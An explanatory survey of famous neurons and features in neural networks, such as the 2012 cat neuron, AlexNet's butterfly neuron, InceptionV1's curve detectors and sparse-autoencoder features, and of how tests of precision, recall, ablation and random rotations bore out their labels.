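# Celebrated neurons and features in neural networks, and how they held up when tested

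## What it means for a neuron or feature to pass a test

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or a guess at the next word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, adjusting them until the outputs are right. The resulting system works, but its builders cannot understand its inner steps. Interpretability is the research field that tries to understand them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the field back at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that individual neurons in small networks could come to represent recognizable properties.

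Most people outside interpretability research know it through a few striking examples: a neuron for cats, a neuron for curves, a neuron for Donald Trump, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Each example labels a small part of a network with a word or name. The label implies several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

### How a neuron gets its name

A neuron is one unit of a trained network. It multiplies each number it receives from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs a single number, its activation. In an image network, it outputs one number for each position in the image. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is above zero.

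To name a neuron, a researcher runs a large dataset through the network and finds the inputs that activate the neuron most, called its top examples. If the top twenty all show cats, the researcher calls the neuron a cat neuron. For image networks, researchers can also use feature visualization, in which an optimization procedure alters an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

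For years people labelled units by reading through their top activating examples, but now a language model often does it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, describes a typical routine in which the top examples are fetched, condensed into a summary of the evidence, and used to produce a short label. The paper sensibly treats these labels as reading aids, not definitive names. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. To reach the middle grade, the label has to predict whether the unit fires on inputs that weren't used in writing it. The top grade also requires testing the label on near misses chosen to expose its errors.

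### More concepts than neurons

Some neurons seem to respond to only one concept, and researchers call these monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image network InceptionV1, describes a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization for that neuron produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle trait common to them all. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

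The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are neurons. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A concept can lie along one axis, so that a single neuron carries it, or along any other direction, which involves several neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more than *n* concepts if they overlap slightly.

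In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbours in this pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading, called interference, of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm.

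A neuron in such a layer responds to some degree to every concept whose direction points partly along the neuron's own. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car neuron and the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly fire for dogs. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together. If the neuron fires for one feature, the network's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that fires for two features.

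### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that don't align with individual neurons, then sorting inputs by a single neuron's activation measures the wrong direction. Since 2023, the usual remedy has been the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to express the original network's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space proposed to represent one concept.

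Let $x$ be the list of activations at one point in the network for one token (a word or piece of a word). The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is another learned offset. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

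$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalizes a poor copy. The other adds a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, for every active feature, which pushes most feature activations to zero. This penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Newer designs produce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping a fixed number of features per token.

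A feature therefore depends on how both the network and the autoencoder were trained, and the autoencoder never reproduces the network's activations perfectly. Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Even a close reproduction doesn't prove that the features are the network's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of four current autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of those features. On real activations, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Features may be harder or easier to recover from artificial data than from a real model, but given these results, each feature's label has to be tested individually.

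### The claims inside one label

Suppose somebody has labelled a unit (a neuron or a feature) "the bridge". The label can mean any of the following:

- When the unit fires, the input concerns the bridge. The share of firings for which this holds is the unit's precision.
- When the input concerns the bridge, the unit fires. The share of bridge inputs for which this holds is its recall.
- The unit has no second role, such as firing for Korean text as well.
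- The unit affects the network's output in the way the label suggests.
- The unit is representative, meaning typical of the units in the same network or dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues used a similar list for each feature they studied closely, and an earlier team divided its argument for curve-detecting neurons into four claims.

Precision and recall can differ widely. In an invented example, 100 tokens in a million-token text are about a bridge. A feature fires on 1,000 tokens, including 80 of the 100 about the bridge, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%.

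| | About the bridge | Not about the bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 20 | 998,980 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The feature fires on 80 of the 100 bridge tokens, so its recall is 80%. Those 80 are among 1,000 tokens it fires on in total, so its precision is 8%. All of the top 20 examples can still show the bridge, because they are only the strongest 2% of the firings. The other 920 firings may be weak responses to tunnels, ferries and other bridges, which rank too low to appear among the top examples.

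Whether "the bridge" is a bad label depends on how it is used. Bridge tokens are 800 times as common among the firings as in the text overall, so the feature carries real information. But someone who used it as an alarm would get more than eleven false alarms for every true one. A higher threshold for what counts as firing would help. If only 60 tokens pass it and 57 of them concern the bridge, precision rises to 95% while recall drops to 57%. Real features can behave like this. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script whose precision rises from 25% among its weakest activations to 98% among its strongest. Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on what the model does. That is a fair defence of a label, provided the label is explicitly restricted to strong activations.

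### Testing what makes a unit fire

To measure precision, a tester draws inputs from the whole range of activations, including weak ones, and has people or a language model judge whether each contains the concept. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), perhaps the most common check is to show people the top inputs and ask whether the label fits, which estimates precision only for the strongest activations. The paper illustrates the weakness with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires for the dogs and the cat, and only the label "pet" does well on both precision and recall. "Animal" is too broad but still gets perfect precision, with a recall of 50%, while "dog" is too narrow but gets perfect recall, with a precision of 67%.

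(The two words change places in some papers. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the firing, so their "recall" is the share of firing inputs that contain the concept, which is precision as defined above.)

Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to find inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the unit. In the invented example, a random draw of 1,000 tokens would contain a bridge token only about one time in ten. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having people check every image in a dataset for a single neuron and label would cost about $600.

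An easier test uses newly written inputs. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired, asked for ten more like them, and counted how often the feature fired on the new ones. Among 1,347 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B model that scored 0.9 or better for interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, could not tell 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature from genuine examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

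Eighty-two in 1,347 is only about 6%, but the test is lenient. A feature passes if it fires on text resembling its own examples, so one that responds to the bridge only in travel writing could pass while missing every engineering report about it. The researchers had also excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the texts, which left about a fifth of their sample. One known cause of low recall is that a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one, as when an algebra feature fires on algebra text and the mathematics feature does not.

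Low precision may mean that a neuron or feature has a second role. The 920 stray tokens in the invented example could be a loose scatter of related ideas, or they could contain a second pattern as regular as the first. To search for one, researchers look at weaker activations and at other kinds of data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared how neurons in Google's language model BERT responded to different kinds of text. On questions from the website Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 in the last layer were all about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that opened with a date. In novels, they described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

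Two annotators also looked for patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT's activation space. They agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of these sets, against 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. Similar sentences sit close together in that space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction look coherent. A coherent set of top examples from one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a single role, or even that it is a special direction.

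### Testing what a unit does

None of this measures the neuron's effect on the output. A unit can encode information about a concept without the network using it there, a distinction Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) draw in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For a neuron labelled "years", they propose giving the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" while setting the neuron to the value it took on a different year. If the neuron does what its label suggests, the answer should shift to match.

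Two simpler interventions recur in the cases that follow. Ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, or to another neutral value, and the experimenter records what the network then does differently. Steering changes the activation while the model runs in order to change its output, and "clamping" means fixing it at a chosen value. For a feature, a careful edit is

$$x' = x + \left(f_i' - f_i(x)\right) d_i$$

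where $f_i'$ is the new activation. This moves the original activations along one direction and leaves everything else alone, including the part that the autoencoder failed to copy. An experimenter who swaps in the autoencoder's copy instead will mix the effect of the edit with the damage from a bad copy.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses a working standard that a feature must both fire reliably on a concept and change that concept in the output when manipulated. This standard can still mislead. Ablating a unit that the network normally uses may change nothing if the network has a second route for the same information. Steering can mislead in the opposite direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a normally inactive component, so the result did not show how the model reaches that answer without the edit.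 Steering also shows what a unit can do at the chosen strength, which may be far above anything that occurs in ordinary text.

To find out whether a unit is representative, researchers need to compare it with a random sample from the same network or dictionary, scored in the same way. Researchers who publish famous features often acknowledge that their examples are not representative. Templeton and colleagues state that the four features they present first are not meant to be typical, and Bricken and colleagues call their own "cherry-picked". Cherry-picking features has drawn criticism.

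The following sections cover only neurons and features that were widely publicized and later tested, in some cases by the team that had named them, so they are not a random sample.

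## The cat and face neurons of 2012 and later object detectors

The cat neuron came from a collaboration between Google and Stanford University. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector without labels showing which pictures contained faces. They took the idea from neuroscience, where a "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical brain cell that fires only for one person or one kind of object.

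The 2012 network had about a billion parameters and was trained for three days on 16,000 processor cores, using one still frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Each of its three stages learned to rebuild its own input from its own activations, with a penalty that kept most of those activations small. This made the network a kind of sparse autoencoder that worked directly on images rather than on another network's activations.

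The researchers used human labels only after training, to search for a face neuron. They assembled 37,000 test pictures: 13,026 showed faces, and the rest were random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by the object shown. For each neuron, they noted the lowest and highest activation on these pictures, placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between the two, and treated the neuron as a yes-or-no classifier at each threshold. A neuron's score was its accuracy at its best threshold, and they called the highest-scoring neuron the face neuron. They then repeated the search with pictures of human bodies and of cat faces, and made a feature visualization of each selected neuron.

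The team presented the work at a conference in Edinburgh in June 2012. News coverage focused on the cat neuron, although the face neuron had scored better. Markoff (2012), in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, reported in the *New York Times* that the network had taught itself to recognize cats. He quoted Jeff Dean, who led the project with Andrew Ng: "It basically invented the concept of a cat." Ng was more careful in the same article, warning against drawing close parallels with the brain. Google's own announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* by Dean and Ng (2012), described a neuron that had learned to detect cats. Other outlets emphasized the lack of supervision, as in Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*. Neither the *Times* article nor Google's announcement gave the cat neuron's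 accuracy.

Le and colleagues did report its accuracy, along with several baselines:

| | Best neuron after training | Always answering "no" | Best neuron in the untrained network | Best image template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Cat faces | 74.8% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, some of the body and cat figures differ by a fraction of a point.)

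Always answering "no" is right 64.8% of the time because nearly two thirds of the pictures in each test set don't show the object. That strategy gets about 35 of every 100 pictures wrong, compared with about 25 for the cat neuron and about 18 for the face neuron.

Accuracy also counts misses and false alarms together, and the paper doesn't report them separately. If the cat neuron made equal numbers of each, its precision and recall would both be about 64% on the test set, where more than a third of the pictures showed cats. If only one picture in 100 showed a cat, its precision at the same threshold would be about 3%.

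### Picking the best of many neurons

The researchers used the labels to choose both the neuron and its threshold, then reported its accuracy on the same pictures. This always inflates the best neuron's accuracy, since some neurons do well by luck. Luck can't explain much of the result here, because with 37,000 pictures, chance moves a given neuron's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The same search through the untrained network also found nothing better than 67.0% for faces. Compared with the untrained network, training added 14.7 points for faces, 10.2 for bodies and 8.8 for cats.

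A search through a large pool can also succeed without any learning, because something in a big enough pool will look like a face. Le and colleagues took 100,000 random patches from the training images and scored every test picture by its similarity to each patch. The best patch reached 74.0% accuracy on faces, achieving more than half of the face neuron's gain over always answering "no". The best patch for cats did much worse, so training accounts for a larger share of the cat neuron's smaller gain.

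Another control suggests that the face neuron depended on the faces in the videos. When the team removed every training image in which a standard face-detection program found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

The search reports only the best-scoring neuron, so it doesn't show how typical that neuron is. The network learned without labels, but the researchers identified its cat neuron only by running 10,000 labelled pictures of cat faces through the network, which complicates the story that it discovered cats by itself.

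The choice of test pictures may also have raised the accuracy. The cat faces came from a different collection than the other pictures, so a neuron could have used differences in framing or style to tell them apart. This doesn't apply to the bodies, which came from the same collection as the pictures they were tested against. The other pictures were also chosen at random, without deliberately adding near misses such as foxes or toy cats.

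### Random directions and the rotation test

In the following year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether a single neuron is a sensible thing to look at. The top examples for neuron $i$ are the images $x$ with the largest value of

$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer and $e_i$ picks out the $i$-th number in the list. They replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which amounts to adding up the activations of all the neurons with random weights, and looked at the top images again.

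"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested random directions, which are random combinations of neurons, in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs. In both, the images that most strongly activated a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single neuron. One random direction in the digit network, for example, responded most to digits with a loop at the lower left. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

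The only evidence for this was a few rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. They didn't run the test on the 2012 YouTube network, although they used that network for a different experiment in the same paper. The test may also have been so easy to pass that it couldn't distinguish neurons from random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' later results for BERT suggest.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, devised a harder one. Their method scores every neuron in a layer as follows:

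1. Start with a dataset in which labels mark where each of about 1,200 concepts appears, in most cases pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.
2. For each neuron, set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions.
3. Enlarge the neuron's map of activations to the size of the image, and keep the region above the threshold.
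4. Compare this region with the pixels labelled for each concept. The score is the number of pixels that fall in both, divided by the number that fall in either, over the whole dataset.
5. Call the neuron a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.
6. Count how many different concepts have at least one detector.

A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. Two regions of equal size reach it if about 8% of each lies inside the other. It is set so low because the neuron's region covers only 0.5% of positions, so even a perfect neuron for something that fills 5% of the pixels couldn't score above 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked against each other. The count is a good way to compare networks or layers, but reaching the threshold isn't enough to justify calling a neuron a "detector".

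Raters looked at the 15 patches that most strongly activated each of the 256 neurons in the deepest layer they checked, and agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the neurons. For those 194, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions, while raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels.

The rotation test uses this count to compare neurons with random directions. Suppose one neuron responds to lamps and another to beds, and their activations are the two coordinates of a point on a plane. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is proportional to the sum of the two activations and the other to their difference. Turning the axes back recovers the original numbers, so no information is lost, but neither new coordinate matches a word such as "lamp" or "bed".

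Bau and colleagues did the same with all 256 neurons in that layer of AlexNet, in a version trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's 256 activations at one image position and $g$ for the rest of the network. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and replaced $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, so that each of the 256 new numbers was a random mixture of all the neurons. If the rest of the network first undoes the rotation, its answers stay exactly the same:

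$$g\left(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\right) = g(f(x))$$

The researchers then scored the 256 mixtures the same way as the neurons. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did. They should have matched about as many if neurons were no better than random directions. When the researchers turned the axes only part of the way, the number of matched concepts fell more with larger turns.

This is much better evidence than rows of pictures, and it contradicts Szegedy and colleagues. At least in this layer, the individual neurons are special directions. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reached the same conclusion. The method tests only for concepts in its dataset, so a neuron or a mixture of neurons that tracked a visual pattern without an English name would score nothing. It's hard to see why this limit would favour individual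 neurons so heavily.

### Removing selective neurons

To find out whether selective neurons matter more to a network's output than others do, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each neuron a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class of images that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

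They then ablated neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might mislead researchers about how networks work, though they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for visual features such as wheels or fur.

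Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialized neuron's effect. They worked with a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and removed a neuron that fired for beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that fired for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

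For more than half of the neurons in the bed neuron's layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some large drops would appear by chance, because this counts only the worst-hit of 365 classes for each neuron. To check for this, the researchers also removed randomly rotated directions, and this did less damage to particular classes than removing neurons did. They found that the more selective a neuron was for a class, the larger its worst drop tended to be. This largely reconciles the two studies, since both found that removing any one neuron hardly changes overall accuracy.

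But the bed neuron works with other neurons, each of which contributes to recognizing a class. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five neurons that mattered most for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

Ablation can't settle whether a network needs selective neurons at all, because it removes neurons from a network that has already learned to use them. Leavitt and Morcos pointed this out in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and instead added a term to the training objective that let them increase or decrease selectivity while the network learned. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which reviews the results, networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and learning it can sometimes make them worse. *On the special role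 of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does seem to matter during the first passes through the training data. A bed neuron can therefore have a real function in one network even though another network could work without it.

### One butterfly neuron, measured five ways

None of these experiments shows how reliably a neuron fires for its object and stays silent otherwise, as an ordinary detector should. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this for thousands of neurons in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Their main example is neuron 1199 in one of the later layers, which seems at first to detect monarch butterflies. The last two rows of the table below are derived from their counts of photographs with zero activation.

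| Measure | Neuron 1199 |
|---|---|
| Share of the 60 strongest images that show monarchs | 98% |
| Class selectivity index for monarchs | 0.92 |
| Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 images | 5% |
| Share of all monarchs that make the neuron fire | 94% |
| Share of all images that make the neuron fire which show monarchs | about 1% |

An earlier study counted a neuron as an object detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest images had the same label. Neuron 1199 easily meets this criterion, because 59 of its top 60 images show monarchs. But the data contains 1,241 monarch images, and an activation threshold high enough to select only the top 60 would miss 95% of them. A threshold of zero would include nearly all the monarchs, along with about 120,000 other photographs.

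The selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues hides these false alarms, and the arithmetic shows how. The neuron's average activation on monarchs is 39.2. An index of 0.92 means that its average on everything else must be about 1.6:

$$\frac{39.2 - 1.6}{39.2 + 1.6} \approx 0.92$$

That second average is low because the neuron's activation is zero for about five photographs in six. The photographs that do activate it still outnumber the monarchs by about a hundred to one. So a neuron can have a high index just because it is usually inactive.

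Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a neuron fires for only one image and gets a perfect index of 1.0, although it misses every other image in the class. The index can also be far too low. If a neuron averages 0.9 on one class and 0.8 on all the others, it scores only 0.06, even if the images that activate it most all come from that one class. In AlexNet, a neuron in the same layer as the butterfly neuron had an index of 0.93 for a class, yet only one of the 100 images that activated it most came from that class. Another neuron scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

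The 1% figure is low partly because only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. A neuron that fires for 94% of monarchs and 17% of everything else still carries information about monarchs, and a later layer can combine it with other neurons. Gale and colleagues think it responds to some unidentified visual feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. The monarch label might therefore be wrong even if the neuron is quite specific to something else.

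They also tested feature visualization, the kind of picture that had made the cat neuron famous, by asking volunteers whether the images for a given neuron had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59% of the neurons in the output layer, where each neuron is trained to represent one class, but for fewer than 5% of the neurons in the two hidden layers tested. Even a clear picture wasn't a reliable guide to a neuron's selectivity. Every volunteer saw an object in the images for one hidden neuron, and they usually said it was dogs. The photograph that activated the neuron most was of a retriever, but its selectivity index was highest for computer monitors.

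The bus detectors that Network Dissection had identified in two other networks did no better. Gale and colleagues ran them on 100,000 photographs, of which 300 were labelled as some kind of bus. All of these neurons responded more strongly on average to buses than to other things. For the best neuron, 58 of the 100 photographs that produced the strongest responses were labelled as buses, and for several neurons, none were. Each photograph had only one label, so some of the apparent errors may be street scenes with a bus in the background, but that could explain only a few of the errors among the top 100, and hardly all of them.

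Some neurons in other networks do separate a category perfectly. Gale and colleagues cite small networks, trained to hold several words in memory at once, in which some neurons responded more to every word containing a given letter than to any word without it. They found no neurons nearly as selective in the image networks.

More recent tests show the same gap between recall and precision. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, automatically labelled 64 neurons in a network trained on ten kinds of scene, then downloaded new pictures for each label from Google Images. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its pictures made the neuron fire, and 32 labels passed. That criterion measures only recall, and the same 32 neurons also fired on between 23% and 78% of the pictures downloaded for other labels. The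 "fence" neuron fired on 99% of fence pictures and 78% of the others, so it is close to useless as a fence detector. The "dishwasher" neuron did much better, firing on 96% of dishwasher pictures and 25% of the others. Yet in a collection where one picture in 32 showed a dishwasher, only about one in nine of its firings would be correct. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied a different kind of network, which makes predictions from tables of data. They found a few moderately selective neurons but none that responded almost exclusively to one concept.

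None of these later tests used the 2012 cat neuron, so the only evidence for it is still the original figures. They show more selectivity than luck or an untrained network can explain. The later work makes it more plausible that such neurons are special directions and that some of them affect particular outputs. But the 2012 neuron falls far short of a cat detector, since it gets a quarter of its test pictures wrong, and always answering "no" would get only about a third wrong.

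## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most thoroughly tested neurons in the field are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. These neurons, a few layers into the network, fire for curved lines. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah published a long study of ten of them, all in a layer called 3b. The work took months, though the team had expected it to take a week.

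The team chose curves in the hope of settling a disagreement about whether neurons beyond the first layers of an image network track anything a person could name. Researchers already widely accepted that the first layers contain edge detectors, which respond to a boundary between light and dark at one angle. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge, and it is easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce thousands of test images that differ in exactly one respect. Automatic labels were little help in identifying curve detectors. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the team's catalogue of early neurons, notes that Network Dissection weakly matches many apparent curve detectors to something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly recognize.

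Each of the ten neurons prefers curves at one orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from it. The team made four claims about them:

- **Causality:** the neurons respond to curves, and not to something that merely tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to curves of many sizes, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** they have no meaningful second role. Weak responses to edges and angles are a by-product of the way the network detects curves.
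- **Family:** together they cover every orientation.

Recall isn't on this list, and neither is the neurons' effect on the network's answers.

### What makes neuron 379 fire

The most detailed work concerns a single neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b). It fires in 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is well short of firing on a typical image patch. When it does fire, the activation is usually weak, and higher activations are exponentially rarer.

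The team sampled images at random across the neuron's full range of activations, including negative ones, and found a gradual progression that the top examples alone could not have shown. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Weaker ones came from arcs that were too flat, slightly misoriented or imperfect in some other way. Images with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc at all. The lowest activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

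Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation and sorted them into matching curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and images that strongly activated the neuron reliably showed a curve.

Many images that activated the neuron weakly, however, had no curve that Cammarata could see, and since most firing is weak, these images account for most of the neuron's firing. If any activation above zero counts as detecting a curve, most of 3b:379's detections are wrong. The labels also implied that most curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all, which looks like very poor recall.

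The team attributed at least part of the recall problem to labelling errors. As an invented example, suppose the neuron fires strongly on 0.1% of all patches, all of which show a matching curve, and is silent on 89%, none of which do. If the labeller wrongly marks one in 100 of the silent patches as a curve, those errors make up 0.89% of all patches and outnumber the real curves by about nine to one. The neuron would then appear to miss most curves even though it missed none. For this reason the team didn't publish a precision-recall curve. That is reasonable, but it leaves the neuron's recall on natural images unknown.

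The team argued that many of the images that produced weak firings contained curves too subtle for Cammarata to notice. After looking at hundreds of arcs, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

To check, the team looked at the previous layer, 3a. They multiplied the activation of each neuron in 3a by the weight connecting it to 3b:379, which gave the amount by which that neuron pushed 3b:379 up or down. For a given image, they then used feature visualization to turn these amounts into a drawing of what had excited or inhibited 3b:379. The drawings traced its response to curves rather than to clocks, which appeared in many of the images that activated it most strongly. They also brought out faint curves in images that Cammarata had marked as unrelated, and the team concluded that in such cases the neuron was "a superhuman curve detector".

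That conclusion is too strong. The neurons in 3a that feed a curve detector mostly respond to lines and smaller curves, so a drawing built from their responses will tend to look curved regardless of what activated them. A better test would have been to show the same images to new labellers who knew nothing about the neuron, point to the spot, and ask whether they could see a curve there.

### Weighting the firings by their strength

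The team's main answer to the weak firings was that counting them all equally gives the wrong picture. A barely active neuron hardly affects the next layer, so they weighted each activation by its size. They called the result its contribution to the expected value, because adding up the contributions gives the neuron's average activation. If $p(a)$ is how often the activation $a$ occurs and $P(c \mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that activation with label $c$, the label's share is

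$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\int a\, p(a)\, P(c \mid a)\, da}{\int a\, p(a)\, da}$$

Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated or as curves facing the wrong way.

How much difference the weighting makes follows from the exponential shape of the distribution. If the activations above zero follow an exponential curve exactly, the fraction of firings stronger than $t$ times the average firing is $e^{-t}$, and those firings supply a fraction $(1+t)e^{-t}$ of the total output:

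| Firings stronger than | Share of all firings | Share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| the average firing | 37% | 74% |
| 2 times the average | 14% | 41% |
| 3 times the average | 5% | 20% |
| 5 times the average | 0.7% | 4% |

The weakest half of the firings supply only about 15% of the output, so the weighting removes most of the near-silent cases. But well over half of the output comes from firings less than twice as strong as the average, where the images are a mixture, unlike the striking curves among the strongest firings. This helps explain why the curves' share is only 55%.

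Weighting responses by their strength is fair for the next layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, so a response twice as strong has twice the direct effect. In later layers, strong responses probably count for more than that. As the team pointed out, some parts of the network keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, which discards weak activations near stronger ones. The 55% may therefore understate how much curves dominate what later layers receive from the neuron.

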